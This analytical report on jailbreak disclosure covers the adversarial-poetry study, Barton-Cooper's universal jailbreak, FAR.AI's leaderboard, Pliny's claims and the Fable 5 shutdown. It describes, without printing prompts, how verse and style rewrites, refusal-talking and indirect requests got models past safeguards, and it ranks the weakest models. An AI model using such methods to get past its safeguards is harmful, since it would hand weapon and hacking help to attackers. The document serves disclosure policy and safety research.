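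Some jailbreakers hide new methods so that companies won't block them too soon, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Bisconti said that Icaro Lab, by contrast, had contacted all nine companies before publishing and offered to share all its data with them. By the end of November only Anthropic had replied, saying that it was reviewing the study. Google told The Guardian that it was updating its filters to look past the artistic nature of content, but didn't say whether the study had prompted the change.

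More replies may have come later. In Techyes' *Ai chatbots can be wooed into crimes with poetry*, a repost of a Verge article, co-author Matteo Prandi called the reactions mixed and not very concerned. He guessed that companies receive several such warnings every day. It is unclear how much notice the team gave the companies, so they may not have had time to change anything before the study came out.

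Prandi said the team also had to inform the police because of some of the material the models had generated. Other researchers could easily overlook that testing safeguards may leave them with text that is illegal to keep or that they have to report, whether or not they publish.

### What withholding the poems could prevent

The strongest argument for withholding the poems is that using a finished one takes no skill. Someone who has only read that verse works still has to write a poem, try it, and revise it when the chatbot refuses. Each failed attempt risks detection, because companies monitor their services for suspicious activity and ban accounts. Someone with a tested set of poems could skip most of this trial and error, or write a short program to send the whole set to many models at once.

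The study's results weaken this case. The machine-made poems succeeded 43 per cent of the time, so a malicious person doesn't need to write poetry either. An outsider might do worse without the team's own poems, which the conversions drew on. But withholding the poems probably stopped only people who wanted something to copy and paste and would have given up after a few refusals. There may be many such people, but they also seem the least likely to carry out a complicated attack.

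The idea wasn't very hard to think of. *Mad drunk on the mead of poetry* (2025) is a blog post whose author had joked in May 2023 that Microsoft's chatbot would obey any command that rhymed. Prandi, however, was surprised that none of the companies already knew about the problem. The test on 25 models also probably did much more than the joke to spread the idea.

Keeping the whole finding private would have given more protection, but people outside AI companies needed to know about it. Companies and regulators rely on standard tests, most of which use harmful requests written in plain prose. Bisconti and colleagues argue that good scores on such tests overstate how safe a model is. According to MLex, they also thought the results showed that leading companies were falling short of the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. People could understand both points without seeing any of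 the dangerous poems.

The paper also ranks the models by how often they gave unsafe answers. This helps customers choose a safer model and puts pressure on the companies whose models did worst, but a malicious reader can also use it to decide which chatbot to try first. The ranking could easily be more useful to such a reader than one of the poems, and there is no sign that the team considered leaving it out.

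### Results that nobody else can check

Icaro Lab withheld the poems that were the evidence for its best-known number, whereas the drug-discovery team lost almost nothing by withholding its molecules. If an outsider writes 20 poems and most of them fail to get past the safeguards, the original result may be wrong, or the outsider's poems may just be worse. The researchers chose judging models that anyone can download so that others could repeat the scoring, but this is of limited use without the poems.

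This matters more because DexAI's business is evaluating AI safety, so it benefits if people believe that the usual tests miss serious problems. A reader commenting on *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (2025), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quoted the AI critic David Gerard calling the paper "an advert … shaped a bit like a paper". That is too harsh, because the paper does compare its 1,200 conversions with prose. But the team could have answered much of the criticism by giving the poems to a few outside researchers on request. It could also have published the missing prose figures for the 20 requests without revealing anything dangerous.

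The decision to withhold the poems also attracted news coverage. The news site Futurism, which had covered the study in November, published a second article in December with a headline about the secrecy, Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*. BGR published *You Can Use Poetry To Trick AI Chatbots*, and promised in the rest of the headline to explain how to do it and why readers shouldn't.

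Poetry and nuclear bombs would have attracted reporters anyway, so the secrecy probably accounts for only part of the coverage. That part was avoidable, because a sentence in the paper noting that the examples were left out would have protected the public just as well as telling journalists that the verse was too dangerous to share. There seems to be no public report of anyone causing harm with the technique, though an attacker would have little reason to mention it.

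The team also told The Guardian that it would soon open a poetry challenge to test the safeguards further, and that it hoped to attract real poets. This fits badly with its caution, because more people would learn to write such poems, and some may be better at it than the researchers, who described themselves as bad poets. The organisers could keep the entries private, but they couldn't stop entrants from sharing what they had learned.

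The secrecy had partly lapsed by the following spring. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, a follow-up from the same lab, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) say that they are not releasing a reusable set of attacks and that they give sensitive details only where scientifically necessary. Yet their appendix includes part of what the lab had held back in 2025, and The New York Times printed a line of the verse the same month. The researchers may have decided that the material was no longer dangerous, though they don't say so in the paper, or they may have overlooked the earlier redactions when writing the second paper.

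### Later tests

Sorokoletova and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. It gave unsafe answers to 47 per cent of about 1,200 converted requests, compared with 10 per cent of the prose originals. These figures are close to the 2025 result.

They also tried 20 matched pairs of poems and prose requests on one model and labelled the answers by hand. Seven of the poems and six of the prose requests got unsafe answers. The pairs cover the same four subjects as the hand-written poems of 2025 and may well include those poems. Twenty pairs are too few to show that hand-written verse doesn't work, but the model gave unsafe answers to 30 per cent of the prose requests, which is a good reason to distrust the 62 per cent figure as a measure of what verse adds.

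No outside group seems to have repeated the English tests on a similar scale, but *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) extended the idea to Portuguese within about a month. The published description was therefore enough for others to build on.

The closest evidence on the models of 2026 comes from another Icaro Lab study, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 mostly newer models on AILuminate requests rewritten in five other literary and scholarly styles, none of them verse. (The New York Times reported that poetry had fooled 31 systems, apparently confusing the two studies.) The models gave unsafe answers to 4 per cent of the plain requests and 55 per cent of the rewritten ones. The rate for rewritten requests was 9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 73 per cent for Gemini 3.1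 Pro. The judging models had instructions to call doubtful answers unsafe, so these figures may be somewhat high.

Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) also found a large gap between companies. It got past the safeguards of Anthropic's model in 2 per cent of attempts and Google's Gemini in 62 per cent, and a newer Gemini resisted no better. Both studies suggest that a company's approach to safety matters a lot, and that newer models aren't necessarily more resistant.

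Anthropic told the New York Times that Claude has several layers of protection, and that getting past one doesn't get someone past the others. This is a reasonable caution about the 2025 results, since Bisconti and colleagues didn't test the extra filters that companies may add to their finished products. The Media Ecosystem Observatory found that such additions can make a real difference.

A company would gain little by teaching its models to refuse harmful poems and nothing else. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1 per cent of the converted poems, but to about 25 per cent of the rewritten requests in Galisai and colleagues' test. Those rewrites changed more than the style, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But Bisconti told the New York Times, in the version of its report carried by The Spokesman-Review, that poetry was only one example and that nearly any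 change of style could work. His co-author Federico Pierucci said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that people can reword a harmful request in countless ways. If they are right, the 20 poems were a small sample of the many rewordings that could work, and anyone who wanted others could make them.

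## A research prompt that turned out to be a universal jailbreak, 2025 to 2026

The poetry researchers set out to get past chatbots' safeguards. Two months before their study appeared, Rich Barton-Cooper found a way to do so when he realised that somebody might misuse a prompt he had written for safety research. He kept the jailbreak private, reported it to the companies he could reach, and described it in a redacted post in 2026. By then, the prompt never worked on some companies' newest models but still worked almost every time on others.

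### From test data to a jailbreak

Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS Research, a non-profit that does AI safety research, according to his AI Frontiers biography. In August 2025 he was helping to develop monitors, which check an AI agent's actions for signs that it is secretly pursuing its own goals. He wrote software to generate test data for them.

On 9 September he began to wonder whether somebody could misuse the software's main prompt. He tested this that afternoon, and within two to three hours he had a version that reliably got one model to answer dangerous requests. After about three days he had confirmed that the same version worked on three of the four leading models of the time.

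Each feature that made the prompt effective as a jailbreak came from an ordinary engineering decision to get the data software working. A reviewer considering those decisions one at a time would probably have approved them all. Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina had a similar blind spot about their drug-design software, but conference organizers had at least asked them to think about misuse when inviting them.

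The chemists stopped after one overnight run, but Barton-Cooper kept improving his prompt for several more days and later tested it on many more models. Some of this was necessary, because he had to try the jailbreak on several companies' models to know that it worked across them, and a company is more likely to act on a demonstration than on a suspicion. But a prompt that worked on three leading models was already enough for a report, and each further improvement made a potential leak more dangerous. The later tests are easier to defend because they showed which companies' models had become safer.

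The research went ahead, and Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues published it as *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026). They share the data they generated only with selected safety researchers, because it could help people study how to evade monitors. This preserved some of the data's value to the field, since at least one other researcher has used it for a different project.

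### How well it worked

Barton-Cooper used 179 harmful requests about hacking, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the evaluation he eventually published. He sent them to 23 models from seven companies, both with and without the jailbreak. He tested most models twice, once letting them reason at length before answering and once with as little reasoning as the company allowed. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers from 0 to 1 on how specific and convincing they were, and he counted only a score of 1 as a success.

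The nine most vulnerable models complied with 84 to 100 per cent of the requests in the setting where each did worst. They came from five of the seven companies. Three newer Anthropic models never complied, but an older one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, complied every time. Compliance among the other eleven models ranged from under 1 to 72 per cent.

Letting a model reason usually made it safer, and in one case cut the jailbreak's success rate from 99 to 24 per cent. This protection is limited because an attacker can often choose whether the model reasons.

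Counting only perfect scores excludes vague answers but not wrong ones. The AI grader judged whether an answer was detailed and convincing, and an incorrect procedure can be both. Barton-Cooper also had a coding agent check the answers scored as successes for refusals, but this didn't test whether the instructions were accurate.

Some of the requests also seem to have been fairly mild. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 when Barton-Cooper asked directly, mostly after noting that the information was well documented and public. It answered none of them with the jailbreak attached. Presumably the jailbreak was counterproductive on a well-protected model because it made harmless-looking questions seem suspicious.

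These figures all come from one version of the prompt. He also tried versions with one part removed, but not on the most recent models. A zero therefore means only that the main version failed, and somebody who adapted it to a particular model might do better. None of the 23 models came from OpenAI, so the evaluation doesn't cover ChatGPT.

Averaged over all the models and settings, hacking requests succeeded 47 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for requests on other subjects. One model complied with about a third of the requests overall but with 26 of the 29 about hacking. Hacking needs no controlled ingredients or laboratory, so the answers about hacking were probably the easiest to misuse.

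### Reports and repairs

Barton-Cooper began reporting the jailbreak in September 2025 through whatever channels he could find. In October he wrote to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, at its address for reporting model problems. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

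Someone at xAI may have read the email anyway. When Barton-Cooper first tried the jailbreak that autumn, xAI's Grok 4 was among the models on which it worked most reliably. In later tests it worked on Grok 4 only 11 per cent of the time, and on the newer Grok 4.5 only once in 179 requests, producing an answer that broke off partway. xAI had evidently strengthened Grok 4 after its release. Barton-Cooper thought the company might have acted on this jailbreak, but he had no confirmation, and it could just as well have been improving its safeguards for other reasons.

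He planned to publish after the fix, so he needed to know when it happened. The company could have told him in a short message. Without that message, he could only check by running the jailbreak again, which meant asking for more forbidden outputs and risking his account each time.

Newer models from Meta and from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, resisted the jailbreak far better than their predecessors. Google's newer models improved too, but the jailbreak still worked for some requests. It worked for nearly every request on one 2026 model with downloadable weights, and the developer couldn't update the copies people already had. If Barton-Cooper had promised to wait until every affected model was safe, he could never have published.

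Other testers had much better access to AI companies. FAR.AI told supporters in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found serious flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute that had spent two years finding attacks, reporting them to most of the leading companies and helping to fix them. Barton-Cooper had a broadly similar finding but no such working relationship. He and Gleave have since called for an independent body to handle reports like his.

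The companies may also have had the prompt without reading his reports. In his published tests, he sent about 7,500 requests with the jailbreak attached, many of them to models on the developers' own servers. He withheld the prompt from the public, but any company that monitored its traffic for weapons requests had a good chance of finding it.

### Why he published a limited version

The redacted post came out at least ten months after the discovery. Barton-Cooper wrote it in a personal capacity, so the decision was his, not MATS's. The post gives the test results and describes the jailbreak in very general terms, but it omits the prompt and redacts the usable details in its examples of harmful answers. He also prepared a private report for AI companies and government safety institutes that ask for it.

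He published partly because he had already tried to warn the companies, and ten months is a long embargo by computer security standards. His attempt to warn them is a good reason where the companies he reached are concerned, but a weaker one for any company that had no way to receive a report, since the delay gave it no warning.

He also wanted more people to know about the problem, and he hoped policymakers would demand a minimum standard for safeguards. His results support such a standard because they show that some companies protect their models much better than others. One company's model refused all 179 requests, while another's answered nearly all of them, which is good evidence that better protection is possible. A regulator can use that evidence without knowing anything about the prompt.

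A third reason was that other people had already published every technique he used. This isn't very convincing on its own, because he described his contribution as testing the techniques in combination, and a reader who knew each of them might never have combined them in a way that worked. The argument does support what he released, which left the combination out. It would have been a poor excuse for releasing the prompt, and other researchers could easily misuse it that way, since almost any new jailbreak builds on published techniques.

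Barton-Cooper said he didn't know what level of detail was safe, and he worried that even a general account might help somebody build something similar. He named the weakest models even though he recognised that this could help attackers choose a target, as Icaro Lab's ranking might have done.

### FAR.AI's audit as a precedent

His remaining reason was that FAR.AI had just published something similar. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that an experienced tester assembled by hand. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in one subject, such as chemistry or hacking. This is a lower bar than working across all subjects.

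| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 made by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are for somebody who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. Like Barton-Cooper, the team graded answers automatically and didn't directly check whether they were accurate. The team also had people label 600 answers by hand, and the automatic grades matched these labels 89 per cent of the time. The automatic graders missed real jailbreaks much more often than they flagged false ones, so the true counts may be higher.

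Barton-Cooper's prompt had almost stopped working on Grok 4.5, yet in its audit FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks for that model than for any other it tested. The two evaluations used different requests, but the most likely explanation is that the company had blocked his prompt, or a family of prompts that included it, and left many others working. A researcher whose reported jailbreak stops working shouldn't conclude that the model is safe.

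FAR.AI handled publication much as Barton-Cooper did. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from the public report and sent the companies an unredacted version before publication, to correct mistakes and help the companies improve. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers of leading models and "established security researchers" can request the unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use. FAR.AI also left some of its attacks out of the test, according to its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

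Still, it is a weak precedent. A respected group considered this level of detail acceptable, but too little time had passed to know whether the group was right. Its opinion was also not fully independent, since Gleave, who helped direct the audit, co-wrote the article about reporting with Barton-Cooper. The audit gave the companies less notice than Barton-Cooper did. FAR.AI's results date from the week of 13 July and the announcement from 29 July, so the companies had the final figures for about two weeks at most, while Barton-Cooper had sent his first reports the previous September.

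A better argument from the audit is about added risk. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly half of the expert's 500 attempts produced a universal jailbreak, and on Grok 4.5 more than three-quarters did. Someone with that expertise would gain less from one more prompt than someone without it, because Barton-Cooper's prompt was ready to use and needed no adjustment for different models. By the summer of 2026, withholding it therefore mainly kept it from unskilled people. Withholding it had probably protected more in September 2025, when the prompt worked on most of the leading models he tried.

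### Whether to name the weak models

FAR.AI publicly named the weakest models it tested, and gave more developed reasons than Barton-Cooper did. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that companies had described their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a model with its predecessor, so outsiders couldn't tell a secure model from one that had merely improved. A shared ranking lets governments compare models before buying them and makes it embarrassing to come last.

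The same announcement contains a good argument against naming models. It says an attacker refused by one model will probably try several more, and may give up or be noticed by security staff before finding one that helps. If so, a published ranking lets the attacker skip the models most likely to refuse and report them.

How much naming the weakest models helps an attacker depends on how hard they are to find. Anyone with a working jailbreak could find the weakest of four well-known chatbots in an afternoon, so the ranking saves them a little time and a few refusals. Customers and regulators, who can't easily run such tests, learn a lot from it. Naming the main commercial models therefore seems justified, particularly if the company has had time to respond. It is harder to justify naming a model with downloadable weights, because embarrassing the developer does nothing about existing copies.

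Both publications could have reduced the risk by delaying the release of the names. A researcher can immediately tell the companies how they rank, announce that the gap between best and worst is large, and publish the names a month or two later. This would only slightly weaken the pressure on the companies, since they would know the names were coming.

### A second discoverer

Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker who held back a prompt of his own in 2026, independently found a jailbreak similar to Barton-Cooper's and published it. Pliny's version worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Barton-Cooper had found his slightly earlier, and he took the coincidence as a sign that the weakness was a natural one that companies should investigate and fix.

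Two people who weren't working together found much the same thing at about the same time, so others probably found it too, and some of them would have told nobody. Something similar had happened with chain of thought. Barton-Cooper's silence can't have kept the general approach from the public for long.

Withholding the prompt may still have made a difference. Pliny's prompt was similar but not identical, and its success against one company's model doesn't show that it would have worked on as many models as the withheld one. Anyone looking for a ready-made jailbreak that autumn and winter had one fewer to choose from, a small benefit that shrank as more people published their own.

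Rediscovery strengthens the case for reporting a flaw to the company much more than the case for silence. Telling nobody is nearly as safe as telling the company if no one else knows about the flaw, but if others do, they can exploit it until the company fixes it. A researcher rarely knows how many others there are. Barton-Cooper learned afterwards that all of his techniques were already in print. If he had searched on the first day, he would have known that somebody else could soon combine them.

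Pliny's post also makes it harder to tell what Barton-Cooper's reports achieved. Companies can read public jailbreaks as easily as attackers can, and a published prompt that thousands of people are trying is difficult to ignore. Some of the later improvements may have been responses to Pliny or to somebody else. If publication led to them, it achieved what ten months of private reporting hadn't, but it also let anyone with the prompt misuse it in the meantime. Nobody outside the companies can settle this, because the companies didn't say why they made the changes.

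### Checking research tools before release

Barton-Cooper advises safety researchers to consider, before publishing their tools, how people could misuse them. Prompts for testing safeguards, evaluation software and programs that generate data could all give an attacker a head start. If a tool is meant to produce bad behaviour under controlled conditions, he suggests asking how many changes would turn it into a working jailbreak.

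In his case the answer was very few, and he found it in an afternoon. That was little work compared with the weeks he had spent building the software, and much less than trying to recall it afterwards would have been. The UK AI Security Institute has since built similar software and used it to test models, including Claude Mythos, before release, so his was not the only such project that needed the check.

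The person who wrote a tool may not be the best person to check it for misuse. Barton-Cooper had worked with his prompt for weeks before he thought to ask how others might use it, because he was thinking about whether it produced good data. A colleague who was new to the project and told to misuse the prompt might have noticed the problem sooner. A failed attempt would prove less than a successful one, since an outsider with more time or skill could succeed later. The company would probably see the attempts and might suspend the tester's account.

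If the check turns up a jailbreak, the researcher doesn't have to abandon the project. Barton-Cooper's team published its findings and shared its data with people it trusted. A researcher who checks only after releasing a tool has fewer choices and may end up like the developer of roop, unable to recall copies that other people already have.

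## A well-known jailbreaker holds one back, 2026

On 24 July 2026 a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator said he had a universal jailbreak for all the leading AI models and would withhold it for a disclosure period. Pliny usually publishes his jailbreaks, and he didn't think publishing this one would make the world more dangerous. He held it back because he feared that governments would ban more models, and he wanted experts and policymakers to see the method first. Six weeks earlier, a US government order had taken Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5 offline over a much narrower jailbreak. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed that Pliny's technique works.

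### Pliny's case for publishing

Pliny posts jailbreaks on X, sometimes within a day or so of a model's release. In August 2025 he announced that he had bypassed the safeguards of GPT-OSS, a family of models whose weights OpenAI had just released for download. OpenAI was running a $500,000 challenge for researchers who found new risks in the same models, but Pliny announced his jailbreak directly to the public, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025).

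The case for publishing was stronger than it may look. People had already downloaded the weights, so a private report would have protected only OpenAI's later models. OpenAI had also said that GPT-OSS resisted jailbreaks about as well as one of its earlier models on standard tests, and anyone deciding whether to build a product on GPT-OSS had good reason to want that claim checked independently and quickly.

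Pliny describes breaking a model's safeguards as "liberating" it, which suggests that he objects to the restrictions themselves and isn't only testing them. People who support the restrictions can still accept much of the case for openness. Companies have an interest in making their safeguards sound strong, and a public demonstration is hard for them to play down. Private reports can go unanswered, as Barton-Cooper's did at xAI. If a jailbroken model only repeats what a determined person could find in a library, publishing the jailbreak adds little risk.

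That last point gets weaker as models improve. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws gives an attacker much more than a textbook summary would. Publishing on release day also gives everyone the jailbreak before the company has had a chance to block it. Someone who got used to publishing when models were weak could easily keep doing it for too long.

### Fable 5 and the disputed jailbreak

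On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

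Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, so it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A user who got slightly past them would then still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger than in any previous launch. As a result, Fable 5 refused many reasonable requests, and many users complained.

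Within days Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reasons:

- Pliny had talked the model out of its own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers.
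- Some of the answers in his screenshots didn't come from Fable 5 at all.
- The answers that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information that was already public.
- A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous help.

The two sides disagreed partly about the meaning of "jailbreak". Anthropic counts training a model to decline dangerous requests as one of its defences, so somebody who gets past the refusals has defeated a safeguard, though not the main one. The company reserved "jailbreak" for something that defeats the main safeguard and gives serious help. More importantly, Anthropic was probably right that Pliny had not got anything dangerous. Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which would explain why some of the answers did not come from Fable 5. But outsiders could not check Anthropic's account, because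 they had only screenshots and the company had the usage records.

Anthropic's reply also supported Pliny's view that his posts do little harm. If the answers contained only public information, publishing them added almost no risk.

### Amazon's report and the export order

The jailbreak that got Fable 5 withdrawn came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's major investors. They gave the model software with known flaws, as well as new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but the researchers got it to identify a number of them another way. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

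Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which normally restrict what a company may sell abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

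Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether the company could have avoided this. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* summarises his post). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously. Both accounts could be true, since a company told of a threat without any details might well refuse to withdraw its main product.

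Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, called the finding a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few simple, already known flaws. The company later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are the right way to judge how much the jailbreak added.

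Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic shared the Amazon report, agreed. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes her as saying that the requests worked because they were defensive, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software. Cybersecurity is hard to safeguard because a programmer fixing a flaw and an attacker looking for one need much of the same help. A company can't block all of the attacker's requests without also blocking many of the programmer's.

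The government may have known something that Anthropic and Moussouris didn't. The Executive Brief cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The basis for the suspicion was unclear. If it was correct, it would explain the hurry, but other models could still do the same work.

### Which jailbreak the government acted on

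Some accounts credit or blame Pliny for the shutdown. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* calls his viral post the "proximate cause". This is an easy mistake to make because his post was public and appeared only days before the order, while Amazon's report was private.

The evidence that Amazon's report prompted the order is much stronger. Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' report. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gives the same cause, and Axios describes the phone calls. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, which fits Amazon and could hardly describe Pliny. Pliny's post may have made officials more nervous about Fable 5, but there seems to be no evidence that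 it did.

Pliny's public post reached an enormous audience but led to no known government action, whereas a private report to officials led to the model going offline in about a day. The mistake of blaming the post for the ban matters for anyone deciding whether to publish, because it would give a jailbreaker who dislikes bans a reason to stop posting.

### Back online

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also interrupts more harmless programming work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days. Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for it. The company had also begun drafting a common scale for grading jailbreaks and opened a channel for reporting those related to hacking.

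The government kept a say in the companies' releases. *AISN #76*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that Anthropic agreed to work with officials on future releases and tell them about malicious activity. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model series, GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. One person told Axios that companies now faced what amounted to licensing.

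Officials' response to the next jailbreak was hard to predict. On 8 July they allowed a general release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI launched it the next day. According to the documentation published with it, the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, notes that these were arguably worse than Amazon's finding, because they worked broadly and let the model carry out long tasks by itself. Yet GPT-5.6 stayed available. The institute had special access before release, which may have made its jailbreaks easier to find, and OpenAI had cooperated with the government from the start.

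Personal relations may also have mattered. Willison (2026), in *They screwed us*, quotes an Axios report in which a source close to the administration's thinking suggested that Anthropic might simply need to change its attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy." A researcher can estimate how dangerous a jailbreak is, but has very little chance of estimating how much personal relations will matter.

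### The announcement of 24 July

Pliny therefore had good reason to worry about bans when he made his announcement. Officials had removed one leading model over a narrow jailbreak and delayed another. He claimed to have a universal jailbreak that worked on every leading model, so a government that reacted as it had in June could have restricted all of them.

His claim was also unusually strong. It covered Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released the same day (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026), so he can't have tested his technique on that model for long unless he had early access. Anthropic had reported no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, and FAR.AI's audit had found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in OpenAI's series. The British institute's success with GPT-5.6 shows that skilled testers can find jailbreaks that such an audit misses. Even so, a single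 technique that defeated every company's best safeguards would have been a bigger result than any of these groups had reported.

Pliny may well have found something. He had published working jailbreaks before, including the one for GPT-5.2 that resembled Barton-Cooper's. But he and Anthropic had disagreed in June about what counts as a jailbreak, and that disagreement could apply here. A technique that stops every model from refusing would be a universal jailbreak by his standard, while Anthropic would say that it had no effect on the classifiers.

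There seems to be no public record of any expert or official examining the method, any company confirming or fixing it, or Pliny releasing it under that description. Ten days after the announcement, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote about universal jailbreaks and gave the hacking jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol as the most recent example. This is only weak evidence that specialists weren't treating Pliny's claim as established, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave may not have seen it before they finished the article.

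The silence has several possible explanations. Companies may have fixed the problem without saying so, as xAI may have done with Barton-Cooper's jailbreak. The people who saw the method may have promised not to discuss it. The method may have turned out weaker than Pliny thought, or he may never have shown it to anyone. More than four months had passed by early December, longer than many embargoes in computer security, so an outsider might reasonably have expected some news.

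Pliny could have made the claim much easier to believe without revealing the technique. A trusted tester could have chosen a set of requests, watched him run them on each model, and announced how many succeeded. The tester would also have needed to check whether the answers were useful, since that was the point in dispute in June. Without such a check, the announcement gave the public reason to worry but almost no information about how much.

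### Restraint for political reasons

Connor Leahy had also withheld something he believed was fairly harmless, but he did it to build a habit that would be useful when models became dangerous. Pliny was trying to prevent a particular reaction by governments. To outsiders, both decisions look the same as withholding a prompt because it could help someone build a weapon.

Fear of another ban is a reasonable motive for withholding a finding, because a ban would harm other people, even though a government would be the one to inflict that harm. Fable 5's withdrawal interrupted the work of a very large number of people, including programmers who were using it to repair software. Anthropic's tests suggest that the withdrawal protected the public from very little.

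But this harm depends on politics and may have little to do with how dangerous the jailbreak is. If a government promised never to withdraw another model, a researcher who had held back only for fear of bans would have no reason to wait, even if the jailbreak seriously helped attackers. If the government became more nervous, the same researcher might hide trivial findings. A researcher worried about attackers would ignore both changes and consider whether companies had fixed the flaw.

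Political reasons can also favour publication. Someone who wants governments to restrict AI, or a rival company, could conclude from June 2026 that releasing a frightening jailbreak at the right moment is an excellent way to get a model withdrawn. Pliny's dislike of bans led him to caution, but the same reasoning would lead someone with opposite views to publish the same prompt.

Fear of bans could also keep governments from learning about the worst jailbreaks. Officials most need to know about these, but they are the most likely to provoke a ban, so a researcher who wants to prevent one has the strongest reason to hide them. AI companies have the same interest in researchers staying silent. Paul Christiano's argument for sharing applies here too, because officials who never hear about failed safeguards will overestimate how well the safeguards work.

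Pliny avoided the worst version of this by saying he wanted policymakers to see the method. That is an odd plan for someone who fears bans, since Fable 5 went offline because a company took a jailbreak to officials. Saying nothing in public would also have been safer, because announcing a jailbreak for every leading model could alarm a government even if nobody had seen the method. The announcement let Pliny claim credit, which he may also have wanted.

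The plan makes more sense if the experts come before the officials. Moussouris' public assessment of Amazon's report appeared only after the order. If she or someone like her had explained to the White House on Thursday night that other models could do the same thing, officials might have asked for a fix and left Fable 5 running. An independent assessment of a universal jailbreak could also lead officials to a milder response, though it might instead confirm that they were right to worry.

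Even a researcher who fears only bans should tell the affected companies, because a company that has already blocked a jailbreak can respond much better to a government's concerns. In explaining his reasons, Pliny mentioned experts and policymakers but not developers, although the experts may have included the companies' own staff. If he didn't tell the developers, the delay protected the models from politicians for a while but didn't protect the public from anyone else who found the same technique.

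## How to judge what a release would add

A release's added risk is the harm people would do with it, minus the harm they would do if the researcher withheld it. A frightening jailbreak adds little risk if attackers already have several that work as well, while a modest one can add a lot if it is the first that unskilled people can use. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the researcher has to estimate the difference in advance.

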